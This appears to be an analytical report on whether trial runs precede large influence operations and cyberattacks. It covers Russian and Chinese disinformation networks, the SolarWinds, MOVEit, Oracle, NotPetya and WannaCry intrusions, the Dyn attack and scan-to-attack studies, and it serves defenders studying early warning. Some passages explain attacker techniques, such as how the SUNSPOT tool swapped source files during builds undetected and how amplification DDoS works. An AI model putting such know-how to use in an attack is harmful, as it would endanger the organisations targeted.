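Some evidence suggests that the hoax was a trial. In December 2014, many of the same accounts spread a false story about an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta, with the same mix of invented news reports and videos. On the same day, a separate group of accounts spread a rumour that police in Atlanta had shot an unarmed black woman. Spreading two stories about the same city on the same day through separate accounts would have suited an operator who wanted to compare them. Propaganda Critic, an educational site, also notes that, according to the later American indictment, two of the agency's staff had visited Louisiana three months before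 the explosion hoax.

But no insider has described the hoaxes as tests, and no published document shows anyone comparing their results. Chen found no one who had heard of a department that ran the hoaxes. In PBS News Hour's *Why are Russian trolls spreading online hoaxes in the U.S.?*, he said it was unclear how they related to the agency's routine work of praising Putin and attacking Obama. The hoaxes also took a lot of work for tests, since someone had to write the software, shoot the videos and copy the websites.

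In Russian propaganda, the release of several stories at once is not good evidence that the operator is comparing how well they do. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2019 report on Russian interference describes how Russian media offered several incompatible explanations within hours of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 being shot down over Ukraine, including a CIA plot, an explosive on board and a Ukrainian fighter jet. A former European Union official told the Washington Post that such material is meant to make people conclude that there are too many versions to know the truth. An operator with that aim would release many versions at once even if it never checked which did best.

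The agency's later work does not settle whether the hoaxes of 2014 were tests. According to Meduza, its American desk worked mainly on racial hostility, Texan secession, illegal immigration and gun rights, not on invented disasters. If the hoaxes were tests, the agency may have concluded that fake explosions weren't worth the trouble and decided to exploit anger about police violence instead. In October 2016, one of its front groups organised a protest against police violence in Charlotte, North Carolina. This explanation is plausible, but only the order of events supports it.

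Defenders knew much more about the hoax than about the hot dog event. The chemical company denied the explosion about two hours after the first text message. A local emergency official dismissed the hoax as a tasteless prank, and the FBI was still investigating months later. Hackers had leaked a spreadsheet of the agency's English-language accounts in the summer of 2014, and Chen used it to find other accounts that the agency was running under fake American identities. His article, published in June 2015, seventeen months before the election, reported that the agency was impersonating American voters and was probably behind the hoaxes. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter suspended 118 of the agency's communities and accounts in August and September 2017. Earlier publicity had not stopped the agency from growing either. According to GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists,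 Russian reporters had exposed it within weeks of its creation.

### Taiwan and the "dry run"

In April 2024, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that Microsoft had warned that China would try to disrupt elections in the United States, South Korea and India with AI-made content "after making a dry run" in Taiwan. The story was based on Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks*, which does not use that phrase. Microsoft wrote that Taiwan's January 2024 election was the first time it had seen a state use AI-made content to try to influence a foreign election, and that it expected China to use such content in the three coming elections. The newspaper combined these two statements and described the first use as a rehearsal.

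Microsoft's own dates count against the idea that the Taiwanese election campaign was a rehearsal for reaching Americans, who had already been an audience for AI-made propaganda before that campaign. Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese network that Microsoft calls Storm-1376, had used AI-generated news presenters since at least February 2023. In the summer of 2023, Chinese accounts were posting AI-generated memes about divisive American issues. When fires burned on the Hawaiian island of Maui that August, Spamouflage illustrated its claims about an American "weather weapon" with AI-generated pictures.

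The Taiwanese material also looks like a poor experiment. On election day, Spamouflage posted audio, probably AI-generated, of Terry Gou, a businessman who had left the presidential race in November, endorsing another candidate. YouTube acted before the recordings reached many people, so the operators could have learned something about YouTube's speed but little about voters. In December, the network had counted down to the election with AI-generated memes accusing William Lai, the eventual winner, of embezzlement. It wrote the captions in simplified characters, which mainland China uses but Taiwan does not. Anyone testing how Taiwanese voters respond to such memes would have had good reason to avoid a script that marked them as foreign.

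The best argument for the newspaper's version is that Microsoft wrote that Chinese operators "experimented with new media" and predicted more experimentation. It also found that no single formula had produced consistent engagement, so the operators were evidently trying various things. But people experiment in this loose sense whenever they use a new tool, and Beijing had an obvious interest in Taiwan's election for its own sake. The same caution applies to descriptions of other places as laboratories. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence quotes the researcher Phil Howard calling Ukraine "the frontline of experimentation in computational propaganda". Russia had every reason to run campaigns there whether or not it planned to use the methods elsewhere.

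Microsoft itself stated another finding more strongly in its publicity than in its report. The report describes fake accounts on X that posed as Americans, posted about topics such as drugs and immigration, and asked their followers whether they agreed or which candidates they supported. Microsoft had moderate confidence that the Chinese Communist Party ran these accounts. It thought the questions might be meant to attract engagement, "or possibly" to learn about Americans' political views. Microsoft's accompanying blog post, *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024), makes the second explanation the main one and treats the questions as a sign of "a deliberate effort" to find out which topics divided voters most.

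The cautious version is easier to defend, because asking a question is one of the most common ways to get replies on social media. Even if the blog post is right, the accounts were doing reconnaissance, not running a pilot.

Defenders can use early activity in forecasts without calling it a test. Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), published two weeks later, reported that foreign interference had started more slowly than in 2016 and 2020 but that the company was seeing activity "that may be informative of what might be coming". Russian groups with a record of election interference had become active in the previous 45 days. Microsoft based this forecast on the operators' identities and past activity, so it did not have to infer what they were trying to learn.

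### Half a dozen accounts at a time

A small Chinese network that Meta removed in September 2022 looks more like a series of trials. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) described four largely separate, short-lived efforts between autumn 2021 and mid-September 2022, each aimed at a particular audience. The accounts aimed at the United States addressed both sides of politics. Those aimed at the Czech Republic criticised the Czech government's support for Ukraine and used two local petition sites as well as social media. Each effort used about six accounts, which posted little.

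The network reached very few people. According to Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), it had 81 Facebook accounts, eight Pages, one Group and two Instagram accounts. About 20 people followed the Pages, around 250 joined the Group and fewer than 100 followed the Instagram accounts. A few users responded, and some of them said the accounts were fake. Meta found the network through its own investigation, after automated systems had removed some of the accounts for breaking other rules (Meta, 2022).

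Meta did not call the network a test, though an operator looking for the foreign audience that was easiest to reach might well try several in turn, with a few accounts for each, and move on when nothing happened. The posts appeared during Chinese working hours, when most of the intended readers would have been asleep, so they would have revealed little about whether the material was persuasive. The pattern fits equally well with an office that had a weekly quota of posts to fill and cared little who read them.

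Meta considered the network significant because it addressed a different audience from earlier Chinese operations. In *Meta says it removed China-based propaganda operation targeting US midterms*, a news report on the takedown, Nimmo explains that those operations had talked mainly "about America to the world", whereas this one talked to Americans about themselves. Meta could observe that change directly. The Washington Times (2022) went further and suggested that the network "could be a harbinger" of more activity before the midterm elections.

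A year later, Hong Kong Free Press' *Meta takes down 4,792 Chinese accounts posing as journalists and lawyers* (2023) reported that Meta had removed 4,789 accounts from China that posed as Americans and posted about American politics and relations with China, 59 times as many accounts as in the 2022 network. The earlier network was not necessarily a pilot for the later one, because the article's account of the larger network does not connect the two and China has more than one group that does this work. Microsoft, which tracked Chinese accounts posing as American voters after the 2022 midterms, reported "a small yet steady increase", which sounds more like gradual growth than a trial followed by a decision to scale up.

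### PeaceData, removed while it was being built

On 1 September 2020, nine weeks before the American presidential election, Facebook announced that it had removed a network of 13 accounts and two Pages that promoted PeaceData, a website posing as an independent left-wing news outlet. Facebook linked the network to people who had worked with the Internet Research Agency. Its *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) said that the network was in the early stages of building its audience and had spent about $480 on advertisements.

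*IRA Again*, a report by Nimmo, François and colleagues for Graphika, a company that analyses social media, reconstructs the network's history. Its first articles date from December 2019. The operators registered the PeaceData domain in February 2020, began publishing original English articles in mid-March, and created their two Facebook Pages in May. When Facebook announced the takedown, the website was nearly nine months old and the Pages only three and a half. By then, the site had carried more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic. Only about 5 per cent of the English articles dealt mainly with the American election.

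The network had about 14,000 followers on Facebook. Almost all of them followed the Arabic Page, and just over 200 followed the English one. On 19 May, the Arabic Page posted a report about energy exports that received eight likes. It posted nearly the same text the next day and received more than 9,600. Graphika considered this an apparent attempt at false amplification. A reader looking for a pilot could interpret the two posts as a before-and-after test of bought likes, but the operators may simply have wanted their new Page to look less empty.

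Facebook found the PeaceData network's accounts after the FBI told it about the network's activity elsewhere. PeaceData was unusually exposed off Facebook because it hired real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for. Hiring them let the operators avoid language mistakes that might have given them away, but it also created witnesses. Nimmo and Hutchins later argued for sharing evidence because a detail one team finds tangential may be the breakthrough another needs.

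It is unclear whether PeaceData was a pilot. Facebook and Graphika described a network under construction, but neither said that its operators were comparing methods. The operators had changed methods since earlier takedowns. Accounts linked to the agency mostly copied posts from real users in October 2019, the March 2020 network used Ghanaian activists as writers, and PeaceData brought in freelancers and AI-generated profile pictures. The agency's successors were evidently learning from their failures, but each new method could have been their best attempt at the time rather than a trial of something bigger.

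The network may not have been meant to grow much, either. Nimmo and colleagues wrote that it was "in its infancy", but they also placed it in a trend towards fewer, more convincing accounts aimed at particular communities. The agency used thousands of accounts between 2014 and 2017 to reach a mass audience, whereas PeaceData's English accounts targeted a few groups of socialists, environmentalists and disillusioned Democrats. If that was the design, a finished PeaceData might have had many more readers but only a few more accounts, and a platform that recognises pilots by a later jump in the number of accounts would have missed it.

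### Trying a platform's defences

Published takedowns contain fewer clear examples of operators testing a platform's defences than one might expect, given that the kill chain has a separate phase for testing. In a near example, PeaceData's operators tried to get the authorisation that Facebook required for political advertising in the United States, partly through people who did not know what they were helping with. Any such attempt teaches the operator something about the checks, even if the operator only wants to buy advertisements.

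A cruder Russian network, which Meta removed in September 2022, copied the websites of European newspapers such as Der Spiegel and the Guardian and promoted the copies with fake accounts and advertisements. Nimmo and Agranovich reported that automated systems had removed most of the accounts, Pages and advertisements before Meta's investigation began. As Meta blocked the network's web domains, the operators tried to set up new ones. They would have needed replacements anyway, so these attempts don't show whether they were also comparing which domains lasted longest. Meta took the activity as a sign of persistence and called the whole operation an attempted "smash-and-grab".

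To tell testing from persistence, an analyst would look for variation in the operators' methods. For example, the operators might register domains with several companies and later keep only the company whose domains survived. Meta is well placed to look for this because it knows what it blocked and when, but its published description doesn't go into that detail.

### How many networks were caught early?

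Facebook wrote in its report for August 2020 that it had removed over 100 networks since 2017 and was detecting "these efforts earlier and earlier", often before they could build an audience. That claim follows a sentence about the Internet Research Agency, so it may refer only to the dozen or so campaigns linked to it. The agency's networks had become smaller. Graphika's *The IRACopyPasta Campaign* covers 50 Instagram accounts from October 2019 with some links to the agency, and PeaceData was the smallest agency-linked effort that anyone had exposed. Their smaller size could reflect the operators' new preference for a few convincing accounts as well as faster detection. Facebook gave no figures for the networks' ages.

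The company, by then renamed Meta, also published a report on the third quarter of 2022. Each of the two reports describes three networks in detail, which is enough for a small count.

| Network and year of removal | Began | People following its Facebook Pages | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeaceData, Russia, 2020 | Website December 2019, Pages May 2020 | 14,000, of whom about 200 followed the English Page | FBI |
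| CLS Strategies, an American communications firm, 2020 | Not stated | 509,000 | Facebook's own investigation |
| Pakistani network, 2020 | Not stated | 70,000, plus 1.1 million Group members | Facebook's own investigation |
| Network linked to people associated with the US military, 2022 | Not stated | 22,000 | Meta's own investigation |
| Chinese network, 2022 | Autumn 2021 | 20, plus 250 Group members | Meta's own investigation |
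| Russian copies of newspaper sites, 2022 | May 2022 | 4,000 | German journalists |

Two of the six networks, PeaceData and the Chinese network, had hardly any real audience, according to the company. The count rises to three if it includes the Russian newspaper copies, whose 703 Pages had about 4,000 followers between them, and to four if it includes the network linked to the US military, which had 22,000 followers but got little or no response from real people to most of its posts. The other two had clearly found an audience, and CLS Strategies' network had spent about $3.6 million on advertising. The share with little or no real audience is therefore between a third and two-thirds, depending on what counts as an audience, and six networks from two reports are too few to represent the hundred or more that the company had removed.

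A network with a small audience is not necessarily new. The Chinese network had been active on and off for about a year. The Russian network had been running for only four months, but it already had 1,633 accounts, more than 60 websites and about $105,000 of advertising. Meta mentioned no smaller first phase. If there was none, the operators went straight to a large launch, and the operation would lower the backward rate. But they may have tried the method earlier under another name.

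Outsiders supplied the first lead for two of the six networks, the FBI in one case and journalists in the other. The FBI also provided the lead for a small Iranian network described in Facebook's *October 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020). The network mainly targeted the United States and Israel, and had limited links to one Facebook had removed in April. Early removal can therefore depend as much on tips from outsiders as on the platform's own detectors.

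Neither report gives a forward or a backward rate, and readers can't calculate one from the two together. Three of the six networks in the table have no start date. The reports describe each network when it was removed, so they don't show how it grew or whether its methods changed after an early result. According to both reports, the company continuously removes accounts connected to networks it has already taken down. If an operator returns with a larger campaign, the company may delete it as part of an old case, and readers wouldn't know that it followed a smaller one.

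A dataset that could answer the question would record when each network began, its size at regular intervals and whether the same operators returned, and it would include networks that never grew. Platforms already hold much of this information. The data would also have to be recent, because the latest campaigns described here date from early 2024, when operators mostly used AI to make pictures, voices and video, and people still had to decide what to try next.

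## Large intrusions reconstructed after the fact

Intrusions tend to leave better evidence of a trial run than influence operations do. A takedown report describes a network on the day the platform removed it, but investigators who arrive after a break-in can often read months or years of the victim's server logs, and they sometimes find the attackers' early attempts there. By then they also know how the intrusion turned out, which invites hindsight bias. Early traces are evidence of a trial run only if they show that the attackers were testing something, not just that they began small.

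### The test release at SolarWinds

The clearest example of a test comes from the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software is used by large companies and government agencies to manage their networks. In 2020, intruders hid a backdoor called Sunburst in Orion updates, which customers then installed. This was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through a supplier they trust.

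The October 2019 version of SolarWinds' Orion software appears to contain changes designed to test whether the intruders could insert code, according to the company's *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*. Krebs on Security (2021) notes that this version went out to customers. Cybersecurity Dive dates the first known test to 12 September 2019, eight days after the intruders gained access, and TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* reports that the tests continued through November. The intruders began inserting the real backdoor on 20 February 2020, about four months after the October release.

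The case is so strong because the October version did not contain the backdoor. Attackers who start small usually steal or damage something, so they could always have been simply attacking. But code that gives the intruders no way into a customer's network has hardly any use except as a test.

They also seem to have revised their tool afterwards, because SolarWinds describes the program that inserted the backdoor in February as an updated version. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, analysed that program in *SUNSPOT*. Every second, the program checked whether the server had started to build Orion from its source code. If so, it replaced one source file with a doctored copy and restored the original when the build finished. Before the swap, it checked that the file was the version it expected, since a mismatch could have made the build fail and led SolarWinds'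 developers to investigate. The intruders could also stop the program without leaving a file half changed. The autumn tests may have taught them these precautions, but CrowdStrike analysed only the 2020 program, so its findings don't show what changed.

The test did little, but the October update may well have reached thousands of customers through the normal channel. Up to 18,000 customers later downloaded versions with the backdoor, but SolarWinds estimated in May 2021 that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of them through it. A defender judging the operation by its number of victims would have thought it modest even at its height.

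SolarWinds was in the best position to notice the test. But the intruders did not change the stored source code and interfered only during the build, so the company would have had to compare the finished program with a copy built elsewhere. It introduced such a check after the attack, using three separate build environments. Customers had the October code on their machines but no reason to look for it. Even investigators missed the working backdoor. In one customer support case that SolarWinds now thinks may be related, the company, the customer and two security firms investigated suspicious activity without finding the cause. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, about fourteen months after the test release.

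Reconstructed dates can also change. In January 2021, SolarWinds dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By May, it had evidence that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before the October test. The test therefore came late in a slow operation, when the intruders already knew the company well.

### MOVEit and a flaw kept for two years

Clop, a criminal group that steals companies' files and threatens to publish them, seems to have tested a secret flaw on live systems for almost two years before using it widely. The flaw was in MOVEit Transfer, a program organisations use to exchange large files. CISA's *CL0P Ransomware Gang Exploits MOVEit Vulnerability* (2023), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, dates the exploitation from 27 May 2023, the start of a holiday weekend in the United States. MOVEit's maker announced the flaw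 on 31 May. In the following days, SecurityWeek put the reported number of compromised organisations at 100 or more. SC Media's *Ransomware gang Clop prepped zero-day MOVEit attacks in 2021* reports that Clop claimed to have data from hundreds of MOVEit users and their customers.

The consultancy Kroll then searched the old web server logs of clients that Clop had attacked. Kroll's *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023) describes four earlier episodes:

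- 6 to 18 July 2021: someone sent commands to MOVEit servers slowly enough to suggest that a person was typing them.
- 27 April 2022: similar commands arrived over about two hours and hit two organisations within 24 seconds, so the sender had probably automated them.
- 15 to 16 May 2023: the same activity returned on a much larger scale and lasted 20 hours.
- 22 May 2023: a final burst across several organisations lasted less than 22 minutes.

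The commands retrieved a number that identifies the organisation using the server. Kroll had high confidence that the exploit already existed in July 2021 and that someone was using or testing it then and in April 2022. The switch from typing commands by hand to automating them is the best sign that the group was learning, but the identifying numbers would also have helped it list victims. Listing victims seems the more likely purpose in May 2023, when the commands were the same as a year earlier and there was probably little left to learn about the method. The purpose behind the same log entries can therefore change over time from testing to reconnaissance.

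Axelrod and Iliev's model suggests that the owner of a zero-day should hesitate to test it in public, since discovery would destroy its value. Clop took that risk at least four times over more than 22 months, and the flaw stayed secret. Kroll thinks the exploit was ready by February 2023, when the group attacked another file-transfer product, GoAnywhere, and that Clop chose to run the two campaigns one after the other. Clop may have waited simply because it was busy with the GoAnywhere campaign, from which it listed nearly 100 victims on its website.

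Any organisation that Clop probed had the evidence in its own logs, but only as a few odd requests to legitimate parts of the program. The IP addresses were a better clue. The July 2021 commands came from an address that Clop also used that month to try to break into a different product, Serv-U. The April 2022 commands came from the same block of addresses as four that investigators later linked to the GoAnywhere attacks. Anyone who had searched old MOVEit logs for the whole block might have found the trial weeks or months before the thefts. This search is easy to propose in hindsight, but it could also have flagged innocent users, since such a block contains 256 addresses. SecurityWeek reports that the security company GreyNoise had seen possibly related scanning in early March 2023 but made this public only after the attacks came to light.

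### Oracle in the summer of 2025

Clop's name was also on a campaign against Oracle E-Business Suite, a program that companies use to run their operations. On 29 September 2025, executives at many organisations began to receive emails from a sender who claimed to have stolen their data. Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign*, traced the exploitation to 9 August, eight weeks before Oracle issued an emergency patch on 4 October. TechRadar's *Google researchers say Oracle EBR hackers have hit dozens of organizations* reported dozens of possible victims.

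Ukhanov and colleagues, who work for Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant, also found suspicious requests to Oracle servers on 10 July, 30 days before the first known exploitation. Later that month, after Oracle released its regular security updates, someone at a different address sent similar requests, some of which timed out. In August, attackers successfully attacked another component of the software. One possible explanation is that a group tried one method in July, saw that the updates had blocked it, and switched to another.

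The evidence supports only part of this account. The address behind the 10 July requests was also used in August, which links the two. But the investigators found no sign that the July requests had run any commands, so they could not confirm that these were attempts at exploitation, or tell whether the same people had sent both sets of July requests. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the group usually associated with Clop was involved, and did not rule out several attackers. Oracle's customers had the July requests in their logs, but even in early October Oracle at first suggested that the attackers had used flaws it had already fixed.

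In the 2026 attack on print-management servers, by contrast, less than a day separated the first break-in from the full campaign.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

In the first half of 2017, two of the most damaging malware outbreaks on record each followed a smaller attack, but neither smaller attack was clearly a test. WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to release them. Symantec's *WannaCry ransomware attacks show strong links to Lazarus group* dates WannaCry's first known use to 10 February 2017, when it infected more than 100 computers in a single organisation within two minutes. From 27 March, a new sample infected at least five organisations across various industries and countries. On 12 May, 91 days after the first attack, WannaCry spread around the world.

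The earlier versions relied on stolen passwords, and the attackers had to copy their tools from computer to computer. The May version used EternalBlue, a leaked exploit for flaws in Windows, to spread to unpatched machines by itself. Symantec attributes the jump in scale to this "fortuitous leak". The group therefore probably expanded because it had acquired a much better method, even though the dates alone suggest a pilot. Its earlier attacks may have been ordinary attempts to make money with the old method. Symantec describes no small trial of the version with EternalBlue, so the global outbreak has no known pilot.

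CyberScoop reports that researchers found WannaCry on the network of a Symantec client in February, so the security company had a sample three months before the outbreak. The early attacks later helped Symantec link WannaCry to Lazarus, the group it holds responsible for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. However, the February sample would have led defenders to guard their passwords, whereas the May version exploited unpatched copies of Windows.

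NotPetya, which struck on 27 June 2017, has a more plausible pilot. Its attackers distributed it through M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine. Forty days earlier, on 18 May, a ransomware family called XData had arrived through the same program. *TeleBots are back* (2017), by ESET, the security company that investigated both, leaves open whether XData was a test or an attack that fell short of its goal. ESET gives no victim count for either, but XData stayed mostly in Ukraine and attracted little attention. NotPetya hit critical infrastructure and many businesses there, and reached other countries through companies' private network connections.

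NotPetya kept XData's technique of stealing passwords from one computer to infect others, and added EternalBlue and another way to spread. Attackers might make these changes if a trial had spread too slowly. But XData was working ransomware that locked people's files, and someone then published the master keys to unlock them, along with a story that a thief had taken the code, whereas NotPetya's creators did all they could to make recovery unlikely, according to ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017). ESET believes that the attackers underestimated NotPetya and lost control of it, so if XData was meant to show how far such malware would spread, they learned little from it.

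An investigator looking back for a NotPetya pilot could also point to attacks other than XData. ESET attributes NotPetya to a group it calls TeleBots, which carried out two waves of destructive attacks in December 2016. Between January and March 2017, the group broke into a different Ukrainian software company and used its connections to enter several financial institutions. That route resembles NotPetya's about as closely as XData's does. Security Affairs reports that ESET later found a similar worm, Moonraker Petya, that attackers had used against a few organisations, and speculated that it was NotPetya's predecessor.

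In May, ESET's monitoring data showed that XData appeared on computers immediately after M.E.Doc ran. But because XData had not spread far, ESET's researchers assumed that the attackers were sending deceptive messages through M.E.Doc's built-in messaging system, a method that would work only if users opened something. After NotPetya, they concluded that the attackers had access to the server that distributed M.E.Doc's updates, and found a backdoor on it. ESET has acknowledged the mistake. Without it, the company might have had almost six weeks' warning of NotPetya.

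### Three emails in March 2009

Unlike ESET, Lockheed Martin made good use of an early attempt, which Hutchins and colleagues describe in their kill-chain paper. On 3 March 2009, five employees received an email about an aerospace conference, supposedly from someone at the professional association organising it. The attached PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had acknowledged but not yet fixed. Opening it would have installed a backdoor and displayed a genuine form from the association's website. The defenders detected the attachment and analysed it.

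The next day, other employees received an email about a missile defence conference. On 23 March, a third email arrived with the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup" and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft. The table shows what the intruders changed and what they kept.

| | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's email address | A | A | B |
| Internet address the sender connected from | 1 | 2 | 2 |
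| Flaw | Known, in PDF reader | Same | Unknown, in PowerPoint |
| Method of encrypting the hidden program | X, first key | X, first key | X, second key |
| Installer and backdoor | Same | Same | Same |
| Server controlling the backdoor | Same | Same | Same |

The third email had a new sender, new recipients and a new subject, and it exploited a new flaw. The defenders still caught it because it overlapped with the other two. Hutchins and colleagues don't specify which overlap raised the alarm, but the sender's IP address was the only overlap in the table that was visible without opening the attachment. That address had first appeared on 4 March, and the defenders would have lost this clue if they had deleted the second email as a repeat of the first.

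The 19-day lead time probably mattered, because Microsoft did not fix the PowerPoint flaw until 12 May, seven weeks after the third email. Even without it, though, an employee at an arms manufacturer might not have opened an unexpected file about celebrities. Hutchins and colleagues also chose a success to illustrate their method, and they don't report how often an intruder changed enough to evade detection. Nothing they describe shows that the first two emails were tests, and the intruders may just have kept trying after each failure.

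### A warning about China and an attack on PlayStation

Other warnings point to the wrong attacker. Schneier reported in *Someone Is Learning How to Take Down the Internet* (13 September 2016) that someone had spent a year or two probing companies that run critical parts of the internet. The probes were mostly denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it fails. An attack would build up to a certain level and stop, and the next week another would start at that level and go higher, as if the attacker were looking for the breaking point. Some attacks combined three or four methods at once, which forced a company to use all its defences and so reveal them. Schneier thought that this looked like a military calibrating its weapons, and his information suggested China. He could not name the companies because they had spoken to him on condition of anonymity.

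On 21 October, 38 days later, a huge denial-of-service attack hit Dyn, a company that translated website names into numerical addresses so that browsers could find the sites. Twitter, Amazon, PayPal and many other sites became unreachable or unreliable for several hours. In *Spitballing IoT Security*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, the programmer Eric Raymond argued that the attackers had demanded no ransom and stolen no data, so they must have been preparing for cyberwar or terrorism. He thought the attack fitted a Chinese military probe "perfectly".

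Schneier did not make this connection. The day after the attack, he wrote in *DDoS Attacks against Dyn* (Schneier on Security, 2016) that he didn't think China was responsible, "despite how prescient that essay seems right now". In November, he suggested in *Lessons From the Dyn DDoS Attack* (Schneier on Security, 2016) that the culprits were hackers angry with Dyn for helping the journalist Brian Krebs expose two sellers of such attacks. He added that nobody knew for sure who was behind the earlier probing either.

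His second guess also seems to have been wrong. According to the US Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*, a person who was a minor at the time of the attack admitted in 2020 to taking part. In September and October 2016, this person and others built a botnet, a collection of hijacked devices such as internet-connected cameras. The group wanted to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline. Channel Futures' *Dyn Might Have Been Collateral Damage in Mirai Attack on Gaming Infrastructure* explains that Dyn was affected because the Dyn addresses under attack belonged to servers that directed traffic to PlayStation. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in revenue.

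The botnet was a variant of Mirai, whose source code had become public on 30 September, three weeks before the attack. The creators of the original pleaded guilty in a separate case, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. In September, Mirai had already been used in a record-breaking attack on Krebs's website. A better warning of the Dyn attack was therefore that anyone could now download a tool known to be this powerful. A defender looking for pilots by a single patient attacker would have paid too little attention to this.

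The Justice Department mentions no trial run against Dyn, which was not the group's real target. Members of the group had attacked gamers and gaming platforms since about 2015. Those attacks gave them practice, but they were the group's usual activity.

Schneier's account of the probing may still have been accurate, but its usefulness depended on how readers acted on it. A company that added a second provider as a backup to Dyn would have been better protected whoever the attacker was. A government that retaliated against China over the Dyn attack would have punished the wrong party.

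### What chosen cases can establish

| Large operation | Known earlier activity | Interval | Who had traces of it | Evidence of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds backdoor, from February 2020 | Test code in an October 2019 release | About 4 months | SolarWinds and its customers | Strong |
| MOVEit thefts, from 27 May 2023 | Four episodes from July 2021 | Over 22 months from the first, 5 days from the last | Organisations using MOVEit | Fairly strong |
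| Oracle thefts, from 9 August 2025 | Suspicious requests on 10 July | 30 days | Oracle's customers | Weak |
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | XData, 18 May | 40 days | ESET and XData's victims | Disputable |
| WannaCry outbreak, 12 May 2017 | One organisation in February, at least five from late March | 91 days | Symantec and the victims | Weak |
| Dyn attack, 21 October 2016 | No trial known | None | Nobody | None |

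SolarWinds establishes that capable intruders sometimes run pilots, and the MOVEit case establishes that traces of one can survive in the logs of ordinary servers for almost two years. But nobody who had traces of the early activity in the table recognised what was coming, so the intervals measure only how much warning was theoretically possible. They also depend on which episode the investigator counts as the first.

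Five of these six operations had a smaller early phase, but that proportion is not a reliable estimate of the backward rate. The six are well documented partly because investigators found something interesting in their past. A pilot becomes known only if a large attack follows, the victims keep their logs, and someone reads them and publishes the result. CISA's advisory lists earlier Clop campaigns against GoAnywhere and against Accellion, another maker of file-transfer products. If nobody searched those victims' old logs as thoroughly as Kroll searched its clients', the lack of a known pilot in those campaigns is very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

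We can learn even less from the cases about the forward rate, because they all begin with an attack that became large. For example, Kroll mentions Clop's attempt on Serv-U in July 2021 only because it helps identify who was probing MOVEit that month, and does not follow up on what happened after the attempt.

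## How often scanning and probing come before attacks

Case studies can't show how often scanning and probing are followed by attacks. Network sensors come closer because they record traffic before anyone knows which sources will go on to attack. Many of these sensors are honeypots, decoy systems built to attract and record attackers. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost all of its traffic is suspicious. But sensors mostly pick up probing, which may have nothing to do with a pilot campaign.

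### Two computers in Maryland

*An experimental evaluation to determine if port scans are precursors* (Panjwani, Tan and colleagues, 2005) tested the common belief that a port scan means an attack is coming. A port scan checks which of a computer's entry points are open, while a vulnerability scan looks for particular flaws behind them. The researchers recorded 48 days of traffic to two computers on a busy network and grouped the scans and attacks with the same source address and target computer.

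According to Computerwoche's *Port scans don't always precede network hacks*, a connection counted as a port scan if it had fewer than five data packets, a vulnerability scan if it had five to 12, and an attack if it had more than 12.

More than half of the attacks followed no scan of any kind, and port scans preceded only 5 per cent, according to Internet News' *Do Hackers Look Before They Leap?* (2005). LinuxSecurity's *Security Expert Finds Port Scans Not Tied To Hack Attacks* adds that the 5 per cent refers to port scans alone, and that nearly three-quarters of the attacks that did follow a scan came after both a port scan and a vulnerability scan. This is at most about 37 per cent of all attacks.

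These are backward rates, because they start from attacks and look for earlier scans. The news coverage confused them with forward rates. LinuxSecurity's article says that few port scans result in an attack, but supports this with the 5 per cent figure, which is a backward rate. Michel Cukier, one of the researchers, also said that an attack was much more likely after a combination of scans. He may well be right, but the three-quarters figure doesn't show it, because it would be the same whether 30 attacks had followed 40 double scans or 40,000.

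Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, which monitors internet threats, objected to counting packets instead of reading them. SQL Slammer, a worm that spread in 2003, could attack with a single packet, so some of the "port scans" may have been attacks. Matching scans to attacks by address is also a weakness, because if an intruder scanned from one machine and attacked from another, the attack would appear to have come without a scan beforehand.

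### Forty-eight decoys and their scanners

Later researchers got around the address problem for one kind of attack. In an amplification attack, the attacker sends small requests to many innocent servers and forges the victim's address as the return address, so the servers flood the victim with much larger replies. These requests don't identify the attacker. But the attacker first needs a list of servers that will reply, and whoever scans for them has to use a real address to receive the answers.

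In *Identifying the Scan and Attack Infrastructures Behind Amplification DDoS Attacks*, Krupp, Backes and Rossow ran a honeypot on 48 addresses, 16 in each of three networks. It answered each scanner from only half of the addresses in each network, chosen by a secret formula, so almost every scanner that covered all 48 got a different list of 24. When an attack used the honeypot, the researchers looked for a scanner whose list included every honeypot address the attack used.

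The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose an attack uses five decoys in one network, four in another and six in the third. The chance that all five in the first network were among the eight that answered a given scanner is 165 in 12,870, or 1.3 per cent. The chances for the other two networks are 3.8 and 0.35 per cent. Multiplying the three chances gives about one in 580,000. With 200 scanners on record, the chance that any of them matches by accident is still about 0.03 per cent.

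The honeypot recorded 1,351,852 attacks in 23 weeks from November 2015. Krupp and colleagues defined an attack as at least 100 packets sent to one port, apparently from the same source, with no gap longer than an hour. They treated any address that had contacted a decoy and received an answer as a possible scanner. For 58 per cent of the attacks, they identified a single scanner with at least 99.9 per cent confidence. Only 2.5 per cent of attacks matched no scanner, and most of those had probably used a list merged from several scans.

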